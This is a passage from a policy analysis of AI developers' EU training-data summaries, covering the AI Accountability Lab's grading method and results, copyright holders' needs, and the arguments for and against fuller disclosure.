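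Google's summary is more explicit than OpenAI's about which models it covers. It names seven models besides Gemini 3 Pro, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the AI Accountability Lab counts as missing a summary. But Google introduces the list with "such as", so the summary may also cover models that are not listed.

### Reasons for leaving things out

None of the six companies cites trade secrets in its summary or explains why it lists few or no domains. Meta comes closest to giving a reason, writing that its "policy" is to provide information about crawlers through its developer site. SpacexAI says that the collection dates of some public datasets are "not known".

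On an undated help page, Mistral AI says more directly than in its summaries that it does not disclose its training datasets, because keeping them private helps protect its intellectual property and the quality of its models. But the Commission already allowed for trade secrets when it decided what to leave out of the template, so a provider that cites them to withhold a field still in the template is applying that allowance a second time.

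### What the size bands can tell

Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared the bands for 11 models in July 2026. Six had more than 10 trillion tokens of text: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark, Apertus-70B and SmolLM3-3B. The other five had between 1 billion and 10 trillion. SmolLM3-3B is an open model with only three billion parameters, so the band indicates little about how large or capable a model is. Ministral 3 3B, which was not in the comparison, is also in the top band.

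Of the five models in the middle band, only Bria AI's came with an actual figure: up to 19.2 billion tokens.

Other kinds of data are harder still to compare because the companies measure them differently. Meta reported more than 10 trillion tokens for images and video combined, and also reported audio in tokens, instead of using the template's units. Maynard lists Muse Spark in the highest band for all three, but readers cannot convert Meta's figures into numbers of images or hours without knowing how Meta turns each kind of data into tokens.

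Anthropic reports no audio or video for Claude Opus 5, but it says that speech-to-text models supplied some of its synthetic data. It may therefore have counted transcripts as text where OpenAI counted them as audio. If so, the two companies could have used similar recordings but reported them differently.

The bands are most useful when a provider is near a boundary. They show that OpenAI's video data grew, and that Mistral AI trained its small model on at most a billion images while the larger developers that counted images used more. They cannot show further growth in text once a company is above 10 trillion tokens.

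### What a detailed answer looks like

The Swiss National AI Institute selected the same size band for Apertus 1.5's text data as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's, but also gave the actual figure, 17 trillion tokens. Its summary lists 18 datasets, six each for text, audio and images, while OpenAI's lists one. It describes the contents of each dataset, gives the licence, and links to the data for most of them.

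These entries are specific enough for people to look for their own data. VoxPopuli consists of recordings from the European Parliament. GigaSpeech has about 10,000 hours of English speech from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, so a podcaster who reads the summary knows where to look for recordings of her voice. FineWeb-2 is a filtered version of Common Crawl with text in more than 1,000 languages. The summary does not list the websites in it, but anyone can download the dataset and search for them.

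The institute is similarly precise about opt-outs. It removed the pages of websites that had blocked at least one of the common AI crawlers by January 2025, including copies of those pages in crawls going back to 2013. It also changed the training to make the model less likely to reproduce copyrighted text. A language model learns by predicting each token of a passage from the ones before it. The institute excluded about one token in 50 from these predictions, so that the model should not be able to memorize longer passages.

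The summary for Apertus was easier to complete than those for the commercial models because the institute used no licensed data, private datasets or user data. It therefore had no contracts to keep confidential and little data that a competitor could not already download. The Apertus summary shows that a provider can describe public datasets fully, but it is less useful as a guide to describing a large private collection.

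Even this summary has gaps. The Swiss National AI Institute ticked "Yes" for both crawling and synthetic data but did not give the crawler's name, the crawl dates, the domains or the models that generated the data. For the earlier Apertus-70B, Maynard recorded "No" for both. Either the project began crawling and generating data for version 1.5, or some of these answers are wrong.

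## How detailed and useful are the summaries?

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) had graded 64 of the 80 summaries it had found. Each gets one grade for "transparency" and another for "usefulness", from A+ to F. Small open projects have the highest grades. Most large developers get a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

### From 242 questions to two grades

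Blankvoort and colleagues developed the method before any of the largest developers had published a summary. They broke the template into separate pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them. For each question, an evaluator scores the summary's answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25.

The researchers weighted each piece of information by how important they consider it. The format of a date counts for 1 point. The list of crawled domains counts for 100 points, 25 for each of four questions about whether the list exists, is accurate, is easy to access and is easy to read.

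Transparency questions cover whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness questions cover whether the intended readers can access and understand it. The score is the percentage of available points that the summary earned, excluding questions that don't apply, so a provider that did no crawling loses no points for listing no domains. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets the minimum at 95% for an A+, 90% for an A, 80% for a B+, 75% for a B, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C, 40% for a D+ and 25% for a D. It labels a C+ "adequate" and a D+ "inadequate".

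AIAL assumes that a statement is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. A provider that invented its list of domains would therefore get full marks until someone discovered that the list was false.

The first five evaluations, from January 2026, gave these results:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
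| Bria 3.2 | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

Apertus, Bria and SmolLM3 scored 100% for crawled data because their developers reported no crawling. Bielik's developers did crawl data, and its summary scored only 51% for usefulness in that section.

Phi-4 came last, with an F, because Microsoft left out whole sections and gave some irrelevant answers. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as a public summary, so it may not have intended it as one.

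### Where GPT-5.5 lost its points

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is typical of those from the large developers. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives it 67.59% for transparency (C+) and 47.52% for usefulness (D+). The evaluation covers the 26 June version, which OpenAI has since updated.

| Section | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 87% | 66% | Hard to find; no record of changes |
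| General information | 67% | 91% | No list of languages; generic contact address |
| Public datasets | 50% | 8% | Names only Common Crawl |
| Private datasets | 35% | 100% | Lacks recommended details |
| Crawled data | 73% | 24% | No proper list of domains; inexact dates |
| User data | 74% | 50% | Product descriptions scattered over several pages |
| Synthetic and other data | 93% | 71% | Nothing on what the generating models were trained on |
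| Data processing | 90% | 57% | Says only what filtering "may include"; nothing on opt-outs in third-party datasets |

The 100% for private datasets is much higher than the 35% because the only usefulness question for that section was whether a reader without expertise could understand the description. OpenAI's description contained so little that it was easy to understand.

The missing list of domains lowered the scores the most. With AIAL's published weights, the scores come to 826 of 1,222 points for transparency and 153.5 of 323 for usefulness. A full list would have added 50 points to each, raising usefulness to 63%, a C+, and transparency to 72%, still a C+.

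AIAL says OpenAI lost points mainly by giving high-level information where the template encourages more detail. But the European Commission describes the template as a common minimum baseline, and a provider that stops at the minimum has not broken the rule. Under the same weights, OpenAI lost about 115 transparency points for omitting recommended details of its private datasets, suggested details of the sites it crawled, and regional and demographic features. Nearly a third of the points it lost therefore have little to do with compliance. Without those questions, it would have scored 75% after rounding, just short of a B, so its grade would have stayed the same.

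How AIAL adds up the points matters more. The 2026 paper describes averaging the scores of the eight sections, which would have given OpenAI 58% for usefulness, a C. The published score instead pools all the points, so sections with many heavily weighted questions count for more.

### The grades in December 2026

The AI Accountability Lab table of early December includes these providers:

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
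|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+, A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A, B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+, B+ |
| Bria AI | 2 | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | B, C+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ (one), C (seven) | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+ (three), D (one) |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
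| Microsoft | 8 | C+ (seven), D (one) | C to F |

Of the 64 summaries, 46 got a C+ or C for transparency. For usefulness, 44 fell below the C+ that AIAL regards as adequate. Microsoft's Phi-4 is still last, with its original grades of D for transparency and F for usefulness.

Small differences in grade don't mean much. Google gets a C for usefulness and OpenAI a D+, but OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 was less than three percentage points short of a C. OpenAI named Common Crawl, its own crawler and three models that generated synthetic data, while Google named no public dataset and only linked to a list of its crawlers. A website owner would probably learn more from OpenAI's summary.

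The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide to explain in this way, but it is not a simple measure of honesty either. Open projects that train on public data can name their sources without revealing commercially sensitive information. Bria AI sells products, but it trains only on licensed data, and the template asks very little about such data. NVIDIA is a better comparison for OpenAI because it is a large commercial developer, and it got a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. But NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so it too has less to lose by describing its data.

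The graders also have their own views on how detailed the summaries should be. Mozilla, which paid for the research, had helped write a blueprint that asked for far more detail than the Commission's template does, and Gahntz co-wrote both the blueprint and the 2026 paper. For the first five summaries, one evaluator scored each document and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the second evaluator started from the first one's answers. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tested the method with rightsholders, providers or regulators.

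AI Accountability Lab says that low-quality summaries are "likely" not to meet the legal duty. The individual faults can support this claim in a way that the grade alone can't, because some of them are failures to answer an explicit question in the template.

### What a copyright holder could do with the missing facts

In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab published a list of general complaints about the summaries. Some of these complaints matter much more than others to someone who wants to enforce a copyright.

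Summaries are very hard to find. OpenAI, for example, links to them from a general help page about the AI Act rather than from its model documentation. Providers could fix this quickly, and the rules already require them to publish the summary alongside the model. AIAL's list now makes up for much of the problem, and Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office run an official portal.

The missing domains are a more serious problem. A news site that found itself on a provider's list could compare the crawling dates with the date on which it reserved its rights, then ask for a licence, complain to the AI Office or sue. AIAL's example is Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, while Anthropic's summaries name no scraped domains. But Reddit sued without a list, and very large sites can study their own server logs. The smallest sites would fall below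 the 10% cut-off anyway. The list would probably help medium-sized publishers most, since they are big enough to appear on it but may not have the staff to track crawlers.

AIAL also objects that providers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Common Crawl publishes a searchable index for each version, so if a provider named the version, a publisher could check which of its pages the provider had obtained, though not which it kept after filtering. The version matters most to publishers that have blocked Common Crawl's crawler, because older versions may still hold their articles.

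The crawler's name, which Mistral left out, protects only against future collection. It does nothing about pages that the provider has already copied.

Hedged wording also leaves copyright holders without a claim they could disprove. AIAL quotes Microsoft as saying that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. Suppose a novelist learns that a pirated copy of her book was in the training data. If the provider had written that it removed works from known piracy sites, she could show the AI Office that this was false or that the filter had failed. She couldn't do that if the provider had written only that it "may" remove such works.

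AIAL also complains that no summary mentions the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Such an admission would help claimants, but the template has no question about litigation, and a lawsuit may concern data that the provider used for an older model and not the one summarized. The omission is suspicious only if the source belongs in one of the template's fields, as a freely downloadable collection of pirated books would if it exceeded the 3% threshold. AIAL makes a stronger point when it asks what providers do after a public dataset is taken down over a copyright complaint, as the book collection Books3 was in 2023. An author whose books were in it would want to know whether developers deleted their copies, and the template has no specific question about that.

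### When the template is the problem

That gap is the fault of the template, not the providers. Warso, writing for Open Future when the template came out in July 2025, argued that the Commission had asked for too little. She predicted that a company could describe its handling of illegal content with a line such as "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms" and technically comply. Anthropic's later phrase, "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", is not much more informative.

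Warso also gave the examples of a researcher studying gender bias, who couldn't tell from such answers whether the developer had balanced the data, and a social media user, who couldn't tell whether the developer had anonymised their posts or scraped them wholesale.

Bria's grades illustrate her complaint about licensed data. AIAL gave Bria 3.2 full marks for its private datasets because Bria had answered everything the template asks about them, but an illustrator who wants to know which agency supplied Bria with pictures still can't find out from the form. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, published in the Law Society Gazette by the Irish solicitors' professional body, also warns that the template may disappoint people who want to identify and license specific works.

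Warso also found the rule on domains too vague. That criticism is fair, but the vagueness doesn't excuse the large developers. They could have chosen any reasonable reading of the rule, but among those whose summaries reported crawling, only SpacexAI named a site, its own platform X.

### Would longer lists make developers accountable?

A third criticism would apply even if the Commission asked for more and every provider complied. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why the developer put it there. Developers build datasets by trial and error, and documentation written afterwards makes the process look more orderly than it was and hides the points at which someone could have objected. For example, outsiders don't know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose which pages to collect. Orr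 cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions.

This argument is strong on bias, because the developer's reasons for choosing data affect whose language and views end up in a model. It is weaker on copyright, because a photographer who wants to enforce her rights mainly needs to know whether someone copied her photograph, not why they chose it.

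*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in disclosure laws, each a gap between what a law promises and what it achieves.

The *specification gap* is the gap between a law's aim and the facts it makes companies disclose. Some argue that, to protect copyright, creators need to be able to submit a work and get a yes or no on whether it was in the training data. No current policy requires companies to offer this check. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute because a model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, and it can also complete a passage word for word without having seen that passage in training.

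The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Researchers have compared AI disclosures to American food labels. In 1994 the US food regulator sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content because an inspector would need access to the dataset. The EU is better placed than California to enforce disclosure because it has a standard form, a responsible office and substantial fines.

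The *impact gap* lies between disclosure and a change in behaviour. If every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can, a customer who dislikes the practice has no alternative. Few customers would read the summaries anyway. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure laws to serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret the information for everyone else. AIAL already does this, and its grades give providers some reason to care about the result. So far the effect is modest. Of the four providers that AIAL invited to discuss its first evaluations, only the Apertus team had responded when the paper was written. The team promised to take the comments into account, but the transparency grade of its next summary fell from A to B+.

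### The case for disclosing less

The providers' main argument concerns trade secrets, and xAI has made it in court. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. According to Orr, xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI. On 18 November the company asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

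xAI has an obvious interest in winning, but the argument has some force. Two companies can start from the same public web and end up with very different models because one chose its data better. A list of the sites that a crawler drew on most would tell a rival something about those choices. It would not tell the rival how much text came from each site or how the developer filtered it. The version of Common Crawl gives away less still. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason for leaving the domain field without a single name.

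Another objection is that tracing data is burdensome. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that does not sell AI models, argues this in a June 2026 Techdirt article about AB 412. This Californian bill would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they train on. Mullin calls this practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against, and copyright information on the open web is often missing or impossible to verify. He adds that such a law would entrench the largest companies, which could best afford to comply.

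His argument works against a duty to list individual works, which the EU considered and rejected, but not against a list of domains, because a crawler has to know a page's address to fetch it. The argument applies partly to the yes-or-no service that Shen and colleagues describe. A developer could search for a work without knowing who owns it, but the researchers concede that providing access would be costly and might expose proprietary methods. They also point out that "included" is hard to define when a dataset contains excerpts, paraphrases or translations.

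The third reason providers say little is fear of lawsuits. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that both companies and public-interest projects commonly give this reason. It is a weak defence of thin summaries in Europe, since the Act requires the summary partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. The fear is more reasonable when it concerns lawsuits in other countries. EU law permits training on copyrighted works under certain conditions, but US law is less clear, so an American claimant could quote a developer's summary in court even if the developer had followed the European rules.

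Shen and colleagues think some developers may rationally break a disclosure law if the penalty is smaller than the copyright damages they would risk by obeying it. Breaking the law is more likely to make financial sense in California, where the civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, than in the EU, where a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.
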